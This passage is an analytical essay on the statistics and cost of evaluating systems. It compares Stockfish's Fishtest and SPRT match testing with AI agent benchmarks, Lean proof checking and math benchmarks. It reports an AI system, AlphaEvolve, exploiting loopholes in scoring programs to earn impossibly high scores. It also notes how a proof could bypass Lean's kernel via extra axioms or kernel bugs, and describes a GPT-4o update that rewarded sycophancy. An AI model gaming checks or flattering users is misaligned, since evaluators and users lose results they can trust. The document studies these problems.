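That comparison used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between answers and their patterns of use. It had much of the new reward signal's weakness, because a user who enjoys flattery will approve of it in a test as well as in training. None of the evaluations used to decide on the release specifically measured sycophancy.

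Some of OpenAI's expert testers had noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and didn't explicitly report sycophancy. The company released the update anyway because the user results were positive, and later said this was "the wrong call". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had blamed the problem on focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

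This account comes from OpenAI, which called it an early assessment and gave no figures for how much more sycophantic the model became or how much each change contributed. It is still fairly strong evidence that the scores misled the company, because OpenAI had good reason to want a release it wouldn't have to withdraw. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let testers' concerns block a launch even when the test results look good.

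## The cost and number of trials

OpenAI approved the GPT-4o update partly because a small group of users seemed to like it. Stockfish's developers can better judge whether a change improves their engine, because they have the new version play the old one thousands of times and count the results.

Fishtest, the project's testing system, distributes these games among volunteers' computers. The developers don't have to trust every volunteer. Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest* describes a chi-squared test that flags machines whose results differ from the others' by more than chance would explain.

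### When to stop a match

Fixing the number of games in advance wastes many of them, because a clearly good or bad change needs far fewer games than a borderline one. But stopping as soon as the new version is significantly ahead is unsound, because a useless change would have thousands of chances to look good by luck.

Engine developers instead use the sequential probability ratio test, or SPRT, which lets them check the score throughout a match and still control how often they draw the wrong conclusion. *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, a guide for engine programmers, describes how to run one. The developer chooses two hypotheses about the rating difference between the versions. For a change that should improve a strong engine, H0 might be that the difference is 0 points and H1 that it is 5. During the match, the testing program keeps recalculating the log-likelihood ratio:

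LLR = ln(probability of the results if H1 is true / probability of the results if H0 is true)

Suppose there are no draws, and the new version should score 50% under H0 and 52% under H1. Each win then adds ln(0.52/0.50), or 0.039, to the LLR, and each loss subtracts 0.041. The total tends to rise if H1 is true and fall if H0 is true. The match ends when it reaches one of two bounds:

accept H1 if LLR ≥ ln((1 − β)/α)

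accept H0 if LLR ≤ ln(β/(1 − α))

Here α is the chance of accepting H1 when H0 is true, and β is the chance of accepting H0 when H1 is true. If both are 5%, the bounds are 2.94 and −2.94. In the example without draws, the match would last about 3,300 games on average if either hypothesis were exactly right. A fixed-length match with the same error rates would need about 6,800 games.

### A test of 4,186 games

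The guide gives the results of one completed test. Each engine had 8 seconds per game plus 0.08 seconds per move, and the new version won 1,197 games, lost 1,030 and drew 1,959. Its score was therefore (1,197 + 1,959/2)/4,186, or 52.0%, which is a lead of 13.9 points by the Elo formula. The LLR had reached 2.90, just above the upper bound of 2.89, so the change passed. (The lower bound was −2.25, which means that the developer accepted a 5% risk of passing a useless change and a 10% risk of rejecting a good one.)

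The engines play every opening twice, with the colours reversed, and Fishtest counts each pair of games as one result with five possible scores. The 2,093 pairs in the guide's example had these results:

| New version's points from the pair | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 130 |
| ½ | 455 |
| 1 | 782 |
| 1½ | 570 |
| 2 | 156 |

With this many games, a simple formula gives a close approximation to the LLR. Let σ be the standard deviation of a pair's average score, multiplied by √2 to express it per game, and let N be the number of games. Then

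t = (average score − ½) / σ

LLR ≈ N × (t₁ − t₀) × (t − (t₀ + t₁)/2)

where t₀ and t₁ are the values of t under the two hypotheses. Multiplying t by about 347 turns it into "normalised Elo", the unit in which Fishtest states its hypotheses. Here σ is 0.359, so t is 0.0556. Hypotheses of 0 and 5 normalised Elo correspond to t₀ = 0 and t₁ = 0.0144, and the formula gives 4,186 × 0.0144 × 0.0484, or about 2.92. Stockfish's developers prefer this unit because the expected length of a test then depends only on the hypotheses, whatever the openings or the share of draws.

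The 13.9-point gain has a margin of error of 7.6 points either way, so the test showed that the change was an improvement but did not measure its size precisely.

The match requires very little computing time. A 60-move game at this speed takes less than half a minute, so the whole match would take about 30 hours on one processor core, or under 20 minutes on a hundred.

### An improvement of about one point

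Most improvements to Stockfish are now much smaller than 13.9 points. *Stockfish* (2025), a forum thread that reproduces the project's change log, includes the following tests, all with bounds of ±2.94. The hypotheses are in normalised Elo, and the measured differences are in ordinary Elo.

| Change | H0 and H1 | Games | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retuned settings, very long games | 0.5 and 2.5 | 12,800 | +6.73 |
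| New depth component in a penalty, short games | 0 and 2 | 31,648 | +3.38 |
| The same change, longer games | 0.5 and 2.5 | 177,720 | +1.18 |
| Skipping one of the engine's move-history statistics, longer games | −1.75 and 0.25 | 485,004 | −0.18 |

The depth component, which NCM's *Dev Builds » 20250513-1847* (2025) also records, won 45,524 of the 177,720 longer games and lost 44,920, for a score of 50.17% with a margin of error of about 0.8 points. The change had to pass both tests. A change that makes no difference has at most a 5% chance of passing each test, and so at most a 0.25% chance of passing both.

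The new version passed the 485,004-game test even though it lost slightly more games than it won. It was meant to simplify the program, so the developers only wanted to rule out a meaningful loss of strength. The result was roughly midway between the two hypotheses, where a sequential test takes longest.

Even these tests are cheap. If each side has a minute plus 0.6 seconds per move, a speed that Fishtest uses, the 177,720 games would take roughly 9,500 hours on a single processor core. At five cents an hour, they would cost less than $500. Many such improvements together made Stockfish 18 up to 46 points stronger than version 17, and it won four times as many game pairs as it lost.

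### Too many draws

Top chess engines now play so well that ordinary games show little about which is stronger. Stockfish's developers report that nearly 100% of games between top engines of similar strength end in draws when they start from the normal position or any other balanced opening, especially in slower games on powerful hardware. They say that measuring strength accurately at this level typically takes tens of thousands of games.

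Testers therefore use openings that give White a clear advantage. In *New unbalanced openings are used in the SF-Framework*, Pohl announced that Fishtest had adopted a set of such positions, which he had selected from human games. He expected draws to fall from about 90% to about 50%. Draws made up 49% of the 177,720 games in the 2025 test. In a match Pohl ran from balanced openings, Stockfish 16 and a rival engine, Torch, drew 916 of 1,000 games.

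An unbalanced opening is fair only if each engine plays both sides. In the final of season 29 of TCEC, a leading engine tournament, Stockfish and its challenger, Reckless, played a pair of games that began with the Robatsch defence. Each engine won as White, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish with a solid lead at the TCEC Superfinal halfway mark*, so the pair did not show which engine was stronger.

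Treating the two games as one result removes this effect of the opening from the statistics. In the 177,720-game test, counting the games separately would have more than doubled the estimated variance, so the developers would have needed about 2.3 times as many games for the same precision. In the guide's smaller example, pairing reduces the number of games needed by only about 3%.

Some of these openings are too one-sided. In *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions*, a user reports a match between two copies of Stockfish from 500 of Fishtest's openings, with one copy searching twice as many positions per move. The stronger copy still lost 122 of the 1,000 games. The user concludes that about a quarter of the openings are so unbalanced that a small improvement could never affect the result. The objection is reasonable, but one of Fishtest's maintainers replied that there was no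 urgent need to change the set. A set in which a quarter of the pairs are wasted may still be better than one in which 90% of the games are draws.

TCEC faces the same risk, so its organisers choose openings individually. For the 2025 final, they had engines analyse each candidate for 7 to 10 minutes on a very fast computer, then picked 50, according to Chessdom's *TCEC 28 Superfinal openings book* (2025).

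The choice of openings may also affect the ratings. *Strategies for Testing with UHO Openings and Bullet Time Controls* (Modern Times, Pohl and Matheus, 2025) compares two rating lists. Stockfish 17.1 is 54 points ahead of Torch on the list that uses unbalanced openings and 14 points ahead on the list that uses more balanced ones. But the lists used different versions of Torch and different rating programs, so the openings may not explain the whole difference between the two leads.

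### The same precision for an AI agent

Suppose an evaluator wants to know which of two AI agents is better, when one truly succeeds on 50% of tasks and the other on 52%. The usual requirements are a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists and an 80% chance of finding the real one. If p₁ and p₂ are the success rates, the number of independent runs each agent needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

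The 1.96 comes from the 5% requirement and the 0.84 from the 80% requirement. Each agent needs about 9,800 runs, or about 27,000 if a judge grades the work and is wrong a fifth of the time. *evalci* (2026) describes software that does this calculation.

The cost depends on the tasks. FrontierMath Erdős is a benchmark of 68 unsolved conjectures posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model must prove or disprove each one in a formal language that a program can check. The research organisation Epoch AI gave each model one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time (*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). With a $300 limit per run, 9,800 runs would cost up to $2.9 million per agent.

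The evaluator would also run out of problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who selected the 68, has catalogued only 1,217 Erdős problems, and people had already solved nearly half of them. With 68 independent runs per agent, an evaluator could reliably detect a difference between success rates near 50% only if it were at least about 24 percentage points.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. This difference alone is weak evidence that Astra is better, because if two equally good models solved two problems between them, one model would have solved both about half the time.

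Epoch AI then made more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the agent's setup. Astra solved one of the two problems it had originally solved in all six attempts and the other in all four, so those successes were not luck. It also solved one new problem in two of four attempts and two others in one of three attempts each. The benchmark run had cost about $20,000, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000.

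The cheapest solution to any of the three additional problems cost $363, so the $300 limit also affected the score. The UK government's AI Security Institute found in March 2026 that modest limits on computation led testers to underestimate what models could do in cybersecurity tests. Raising the limit reduces the underestimate but makes each run more expensive.

### Matches and shared tasks

Comparing 9,800 runs per agent with a match of 4,186 games isn't quite fair. Each game in a match compares the two engines directly, and the developer checks a single score against 50%, the known score for equal players. Detecting a score of 52% with the same error rates takes about 4,900 games if there are no draws, and about 2,500 if scores vary as much as in the guide's example. Two agents working separately have two unknown success rates, and the evaluator needs 19,600 runs to estimate both.

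A difference of two percentage points also means different things for engines and agents. An engine that scores 52% in a match leads its opponent by 14 Elo points. But if one agent solves 52% of a set of tasks and another solves 50%, the gap depends on which tasks are in the set.

An evaluator can get some of the benefit of a match by giving both agents the same tasks. Hard tasks then lower both scores, and only those that exactly one agent solves say anything about which is better. If d is the share of such tasks and δ is the true difference between the success rates, the number of tasks needed is

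n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

| Tasks solved by only one of the agents | Tasks needed to detect 2 points |
|---|---|
| 50% (unrelated results) | 9,800 |
| 20% | 3,900 |
| 10% | 2,000 |

Evan Miller recommends this kind of comparison in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). It works best when the two agents are similar, as they often are when a developer compares a new version with the old one. But even 2,000 tasks is nearly thirty times the number in FrontierMath Erdős.

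Many evaluators don't report how uncertain their scores are, and those who do may understate it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. Evaluators with errors that size would need roughly three to six times as many runs to achieve the precision they claim.

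### Identical runs with different results

Many evaluators run an agent only once on each task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested how much the resulting scores vary by chance. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bugs from real software projects, with automated tests to check whether each repair works. They ran every combination of three models, two harnesses and two randomness settings ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

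The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Developers often announce improvements of two or three points, which a lucky run alone could produce.

Turning off the deliberate randomness in how a model chooses its words didn't stop repeated runs from differing. Rounding errors and the way servers group requests still cause small differences, which can grow. In one example, two runs produced the same text for the first 93 tokens (short pieces of text). In one run, the agent then wrote that it would search for a particular piece of code, looked in a single file, and put its repair in the wrong place. In the other, it wrote that it would check the source code, searched the whole directory, and fixed the fault.

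Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine passes through all 500 tasks for each agent, and a one-point improvement about 36. Nine passes are 4,500 runs, less than half of the 9,800 calculated above, because their calculation includes only the variation between runs on the same tasks. Nine passes would establish which agent was better on these 500 tasks, but the order might be different on another 500.

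The models in this experiment were fairly weak by late 2026 standards. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) found that the consistency of results varies considerably with task difficulty and model ability, so an evaluator can't assume that nine passes will be enough for other agents.

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each, and tested the results on a million flights the agents had never seen. The score was the probability that the program would rank a randomly chosen late flight as more likely to be late than one that left on time. The original program scored 0.7148.

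The average scores of the six combinations differed by at most 0.0095, while the standard deviation between identical runs was typically 0.0107. In comparisons of two combinations with only three runs of each, the worse one came out ahead between 28% and 44% of the time. Reliably telling the agents apart would take an estimated 39 to 113 runs of each.

Someone who only wants a good program needs far fewer runs. Keeping the best of three attempts raised the score by 0.0081 over a single attempt, almost as much as the gap between the best and worst combinations. But ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules on using data, including the seven highest-scoring ones, so the researchers had to exclude them before choosing the best run.

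More runs of the original test would not have revealed or fixed another problem. The test flights were from 2006, and when Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tried the same programs on flights from 2007, only a third of the improvement remained.

### The price of a benchmark

The flight-delay runs cost an estimated $0.08 to $1.86 each for two agents using the same model. In the research experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, each agent had $3,000 for model use. If research results vary as much as the flight-delay scores did, each agent would need 39 to 113 runs, which would cost about $117,000 to $339,000 before paying anyone to grade the papers.

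Software benchmarks fall between game engines and open-ended work in cost. One pass through SWE-bench Verified costs several hundred dollars, according to *EarlyEval* (2026), so nine passes cost several thousand. A related benchmark with images costs more than $2,200 per pass for the most expensive model compared.

The 21,730 runs in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) cost about $40,000 and covered nine models and nine benchmarks. The total cost had reached about $46,000 by March 2026, when *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) used the results. Most runs were single attempts at a task, and eight attempts at every task would have cost around $320,000, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026).

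According to that article, only the companies that build AI systems may be able to afford reliable evaluations. This seems a real danger for the most expensive benchmarks. But anyone with a few hundred dollars or enough volunteers can test a chess engine as thoroughly as its developers do.

Researchers have cut the computation needed for short-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking, because a small share of the questions accounts for most of the differences between models. For agents, the best general method chooses tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved, and it reduces the cost by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. Each task still takes many steps, and its result depends on luck.

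*EarlyEval* describes another way to save money, by predicting from the first part of a run whether the agent will succeed and stopping the run there. Chess engine testers also stop some games early. One command in the SPRT guide ends a game once an engine's evaluation has put it four pawns behind for three moves in a row. An engine that far behind nearly always loses, but it's harder to be sure that an agent won't recover from a bad start.

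A smaller benchmark is also less precise. One popular version of SWE-bench has only 50 tasks, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) warns that some differences between agents on this benchmark may not be statistically meaningful, and suggests choosing agents by cost as well as rank.

Sequential testing could also reduce the cost of evaluating agents. An evaluator could compare two agents task by task and stop when the log-likelihood ratio (LLR) reached a bound, as Fishtest does. But this usually saves only about half the runs, which isn't enough when the comparison requires a hundred times as many runs as there are tasks available.

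### Tasks that stop being useful

Each time Stockfish's developers accept a change, the next version is tested against a slightly stronger engine, so its score starts near 50% again. A benchmark's tasks, by contrast, stay the same, so scores can approach the maximum. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles from ARC Prize, the best score rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026. Even a far better model could score at most 7.5 points higher.

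Chess testing has a similar problem because more games now end in draws. Testers solved it by choosing different starting positions, which took little work because the rules still determine the result from any position. Benchmark makers, however, have to invent harder tasks, check that each one has a valid answer, and repeat the work when agents improve again.

Published tasks also leak into training data. A published chess opening helps an engine much less than a published answer helps an AI system, because the engine's opponent can play something new.

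The 68 Erdős problems were all unsolved when Epoch AI assembled the set in August 2026. By 29 October, 17 had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. The models Epoch AI had tested by then could not have learned these solutions, because their training data ended in June or earlier. For later models, Epoch AI plans to exclude any problem solved before the model's training data ends. Excluding all 17 would leave 51 problems and make the scores less precise.

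Keeping tasks secret prevents most leaks, but then outsiders can't check whether the tasks are any good.

### Tasks that happen only once

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka could reset their programming task almost as easily as a chessboard, by starting each run in a fresh copy of the files. But they couldn't rule out that the company hosting the model had changed something between runs.

Many real tasks can't be reset. If an agent handles a customer's complaint badly, the evaluator can't make the customer forget the conversation and try another agent. The agents have to deal with different customers, so the evaluator can't reduce the number of runs by giving both the same tasks, and again needs roughly 9,800 runs for each agent. The evaluator can reset a simulated customer any number of times, but the results then depend on how realistic the simulation is.

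Long tasks are hard to collect even when they can be repeated. METR's time-horizon suite has 228 tasks, and only 5 of them would take a skilled person 16 hours or longer. If a model could do half of all such tasks and its results were independent, it would have a 37.5% chance of succeeding on either at most one or at least four of these five. This scarcity is part of why METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were so uncertain. Running the model many times on the same five tasks would give a precise success rate for those five, but very little information about other work of that length.

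## What a proof checker settles in mathematics

Some tasks take people much longer than 16 hours and are still easy to grade. Mathematicians may spend decades trying to prove a conjecture, but once someone writes a proof in a formal language, a program called a proof checker can verify it. The checker accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. OpenAI's recent results in mathematics rely on Lean, a programming language and proof checker that Leonardo de Moura started developing at Microsoft Research in 2013.

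### Statement, proof term and kernel

A Lean theorem has two parts. This very simple one states that adding zero to a natural number leaves it unchanged:

theorem add_nothing (n : ℕ) : n + 0 = n := rfl

Everything before the sign := is the formal statement, and everything after it is the proof term. Here the proof term is rfl, which stands for the rule that anything equals itself. Lean's kernel, a small program at the centre of the system, computes n + 0 from the definition of addition and gets n. Both sides of the equation are then the same expression, so the kernel accepts the proof.

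Longer proofs combine smaller ones the way a program combines functions. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, so applying it to a proof of A gives a proof of B. The kernel checks every part of the term, for example that a function requiring a proof of A has received a proof of exactly A. If any part fails, the kernel rejects the proof.

Hardly anyone writes these terms by hand. Mathematicians use tactics, which are small programs that construct parts of the term, and AI systems now write whole proofs. Both make mistakes, but the kernel checks the finished term however it was produced. Like a chess referee, it can check work it couldn't have produced, because it doesn't have to find the proof or judge whether the idea is clever.

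### Cheap retries and failed attempts

Lean's rules of inference are as fixed as the rules of chess, and attempts at a proof are easy to repeat. If an AI system produces a thousand failed proofs and then one that Lean's kernel accepts, the accepted proof is as good as if it had come first. By contrast, when a company tests 27 versions of a chatbot and publishes the one with the highest rating, that rating is partly due to luck.

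In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten long-standing problems and said each cost less than $2,000 (Willison, 2026, *1st August 2026*). Willison noted that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. That number is needed to estimate the model's success rate, but it doesn't affect whether the ten theorems are true.

A game of chess always produces a result, but a search for a proof may not. When a proof checker rejects a proof, the theorem may still be true, and nearly correct proofs get no partial credit. Four of the five models that Epoch AI first tested on its 68 Erdős conjectures scored zero, though some may have come much closer than others.

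A proof checker also makes it less important to isolate the agent. If an agent finds a proof on the web and translates it into Lean, the theorem is still true, although the agent hasn't shown that it can discover proofs. However, a Lean file can run commands while Lean processes it, including commands that add a theorem without sending it through the kernel. An evaluator who doesn't trust the author should extract the finished proof term and run the kernel on it separately.

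### What acceptance depends on

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes the usual test for an AI-written Lean proof. The test assumes that someone has already translated the theorem's statement correctly into Lean. The AI system must then supply a proof that Lean accepts, without the keyword "sorry" or extra axioms.

In Lean, `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof. Lean prints a warning but lets the user continue as if the gap had been filled. This helps while writing a proof, but a finished proof must not contain `sorry`. An axiom is a statement that Lean takes as true without proof. Most mathematics in Lean rests on three standard axioms, and an author who adds the desired theorem as a fourth can "prove" it in one line.

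Quartz (2026) reported that the files for OpenAI's ten August results contained no "sorry", and took this to mean that Lean had fully verified every step. The absence of "sorry" is good evidence, but it doesn't rule out an extra axiom. Lean's `#print axioms` command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including any use of "sorry" in the results it builds on.

The kernel must also be sound, meaning that it never accepts a proof of something false. Programmers have found and fixed a few bugs that let Lean's kernel accept such proofs. The risk is probably small for a proof written in good faith, but training that rewards an AI system for accepted proofs would also reward it for exploiting such a bug. Independent checkers exist, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others, so a cautious user can check an important proof with two.

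That leaves the statement. Take the claim that n − 1 is less than n, which is obviously true for integers. In Lean, someone might write

theorem pred_less (n : ℕ) : n - 1 < n

ℕ is the set of natural numbers, which start at 0. Subtraction on ℕ never goes below 0 in Lean, so 0 − 1 is defined as 0. At n = 0 the statement becomes 0 < 0, which is false, so the theorem has no proof. The proof is easy if ℕ is replaced with ℤ, the set of integers.

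Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0 for natural numbers, which can make a false claim provable. No integer satisfies n − 1 = n, but in Lean the natural number 0 does. Division has a similar convention, in which anything divided by zero is zero. A hard conjecture may therefore become trivial or false because its formal version includes a case the mathematician never intended. Lean's kernel checks proofs only against the formal version, so it will correctly accept a proof of a theorem the mathematician didn't mean to state.

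### Erdős problem 124

Many of Erdős's problems are only a sentence or two long, and some can be read in more than one way. The question in Problem 124 is whether every sufficiently large number is a sum of distinct powers of 3, distinct powers of 4 and distinct powers of 7, and whether the same is true for any other bases that meet a certain condition.

The answer may depend on whether 1 counts as a power, since 3⁰, 4⁰ and 7⁰ all equal 1. If it does, several 1s are available to fill small gaps, which makes the problem much easier. In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved this version in Lean. The harder version, from a 1996 paper by Erdős and three colleagues, excludes the 1s and was still open.

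The proof was correct, and Erdős may have intended the easier reading in his later papers, which are ambiguous. But the first announcements gave the impression that a conjecture open for nearly thirty years had been resolved. Someone had to compare the formal statement with the original papers to find out that it hadn't.

Comparator, a tool from Lean's developers, can help with part of this. It takes one file containing a statement that a person has read and approved, and another containing the submitted proof. It checks that both files contain the same statement and that the proof uses only permitted axioms, then runs Lean's kernel on the proof in isolation. This catches an AI system that proves something easier than the evaluator asked for. But Comparator can't detect whether the approved statement means something other than what Erdős had in mind.

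Reading a statement is usually much less work than reading its proof, which may be thousands of times longer. But the reader may also have to check the definitions the statement relies on. A statement about fluid flow, for example, depends on definitions of smoothness, energy and what counts as a solution, and a mistake in any of them changes the theorem.

### AlphaEvolve and programs that score constructions

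A program can check the answers to many mathematical questions without a formal proof. One example is the kissing number, the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions it is 12. To check a claimed arrangement, a program only has to measure the distances between the spheres.

*Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* presents HorizonMath, a benchmark of problems that are hard to solve, but a fixed program can check any proposed solution.

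AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, depends on such checkers. A language model rewrites programs that search for a good construction, and a scoring program measures the best construction each one finds. The programs with the highest scores are the starting point for the next round. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of trying AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it made small improvements on the best known result for 23 of them and matched it for 36. It fell short on the remaining eight.

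One improvement was in eleven dimensions, where AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres around a central one, beating the previous record of 592. A computer can check all 175,528 pairs of spheres for overlap almost instantly. Rounding makes the positions slightly inexact, so the researchers accepted a total overlap below about 10⁻²⁰, then showed mathematically that an exact arrangement exists nearby.

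The check shows that at least 593 spheres fit. Ruling out 594 would take a proof covering every possible arrangement, and the best proven upper limit is 868. A scoring program of this kind can confirm a record but can't show that nobody will beat it.

### Scoring programs that AlphaEvolve exploited

A scoring program usually has to approximate, and the approximation may have a loophole. Suppose a program must check that a function is positive everywhere between 0 and 1. It can't test infinitely many points, so it tests every multiple of 1/1000. The function cos(2000πx) passes because it equals 1 at every one of those points, but it equals −1 halfway between them. If the program also estimates the function's average from the same points, it gets 1, although the true average is 0.

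Georgiev and colleagues encountered this on the first problem they tried. They wanted a function that overlaps strongly with shifted copies of itself, and their scoring program calculated the overlap by numerical integration. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one that exploited the integration method and received an impossibly high score. The group reports similar "cheating" elsewhere, including cases where a scoring program relied on answers from a cheap language model.

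These scores were easy to recognise as false because mathematicians had already proved that no function could exceed 0.411 on this problem. The best known function scored 0.37. A subtler flaw that produced a score of 0.40 would have looked like a discovery until someone recalculated the score by another method.

For related problems, the group allowed only step functions, which are constant on each of a fixed number of intervals. A program can calculate their integrals exactly, so there is much less to exploit. AlphaEvolve then improved several known bounds without exploiting the scoring. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) points out that mathematicians still have to design a score that reflects the intended mathematics.

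Sometimes a formal proof can replace the approximation. AlphaEvolve found a three-dimensional construction for a problem about sets that contain a line in every direction. Deep Think, another Google system, derived a formula for the construction's size and wrote a proof in ordinary mathematical language. The researchers compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes, and in one case a third system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean.

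This didn't work in four dimensions, because the proof used more advanced mathematics that AlphaProof couldn't formalise, and there was no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes. The mathematicians had to check the argument themselves. Their experience suggests that formal checking in 2025 worked best for the proofs that were easiest to check without it, though AI systems have since formalised much harder ones.

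### FrontierMath's answer key

Many mathematics benchmarks require only a final answer, including FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems from Epoch AI. The model submits a number or another mathematical object, and a program checks it against the reference answer. The check takes no judgement, but someone first had to solve the problem to produce the reference answer, and may have made a mistake.

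In Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*, the organisation knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed 10% to be on the safe side. On 12 June 2026, it released a revision that addressed errors in 42% of them, as stated in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. A breakdown on systems-analysis.ru gives these numbers:

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
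|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4, the hardest | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

Epoch AI also reworded problems, so not every correction means that a right answer had been marked wrong. But models' scores generally rose after the revision, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, so the old version had probably rejected a fair number of correct answers. The models' ranking stayed broadly the same, as it usually does when a judge's mistakes are random.

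The errors mattered more for claims about what models couldn't do. Epoch AI had used its 10% allowance for errors to estimate that about 20% of the problems were probably too hard for the models of the time. If many of the flawed problems were among the unsolved ones, that estimate was too high.

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted these problems, each of which typically takes a researcher hours or days to solve, so carelessness probably doesn't explain most of the errors. At this level, a problem's author is one expert working alone on something new, and people usually find a mistake by having someone else solve the problem independently. A Lean kernel can check a proof without an answer key, which is a large advantage once the problems are harder than most experts can solve.

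### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that an internal AI system had proved that such a flow can break down in finite time. The company released a written proof and a Lean formalisation.

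Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that the system took 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to formalise and verify it in Lean. OpenAI says the proof settles C and D, two of the four statements in the Clay Institute's formulation. Those two allow a smooth external force to act on the fluid, and OpenAI's example includes one. Statements A and B concern a fluid with no external force, so the example doesn't refute them.

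The Lean formalisation does not necessarily verify the written proof. Bastounis and colleagues show why, starting with a school-level example. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a false proof of this true statement, claiming that the polynomial equals (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, while the polynomial is 1.

They then asked GPT-6 Astra to turn this argument into a Lean proof. The model returned a valid proof using the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). This helps someone who wants to know whether the theorem is true, but Lean's acceptance of the proof doesn't confirm the original argument, which was wrong.

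An AI system that formalises a proof keeps revising its Lean version until the kernel accepts it. If the written proof contains a mistake, the system has to depart from the text to succeed. It may also replace a correct step with one that is easier to formalise.

Bastounis and colleagues found both a different bound and a different method in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes files. One lemma in the paper limits the size of a solution and its derivatives. To control m derivatives of the output, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorems use m + 5. The difference comes from two infinite sums over a two-dimensional grid of points k:

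paper: terms of size about 1 / (1 + |k|)³

Lean: terms of size about 1 / (1 + |k₁| + |k₂|)⁴

Both sums are finite, since in two dimensions any power above 2 is enough. The paper's stronger bound therefore looks sound at this step, but the Lean theorem doesn't establish it. The weaker bound is evidently enough for the rest of the Lean proof. The second case is a bound on the effect of pressure. The Lean version involves an extra quantity and uses different inequalities.

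Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They also asked GPT-6 Astra about both passages, and it described the discrepancies in about three minutes each. Their questions mentioned a suspected mistranslation, which may have encouraged the model to find one, but they checked the passages by hand.

More broadly, they claim that translating mathematics faithfully is harder in general than the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve in every case. This rules out a program that resolves every possible ambiguity, but it shows little about how hard it is to compare a particular paper with a particular Lean file. They managed that comparison for two passages, though they describe the work as delicate and very time-consuming.

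The evidence for the theorem itself is strong. Mathematicians who spoke to NPR believe the proof is technically correct (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen, one of the three critics, thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution to the problem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs, in which case people still need to check the written one.

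### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They fall into 372 families of related results, and OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Dividing 372 by 4,000 doesn't give a success rate, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough.

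About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. For the others, readers have only the written arguments. In *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one of them and affected the other two. It also revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, which cites Retraction Watch. Seventeen corrections among 722 manuscripts is a small share, but hardly anyone had had time to read them, so it doesn't indicate how many errors remain.

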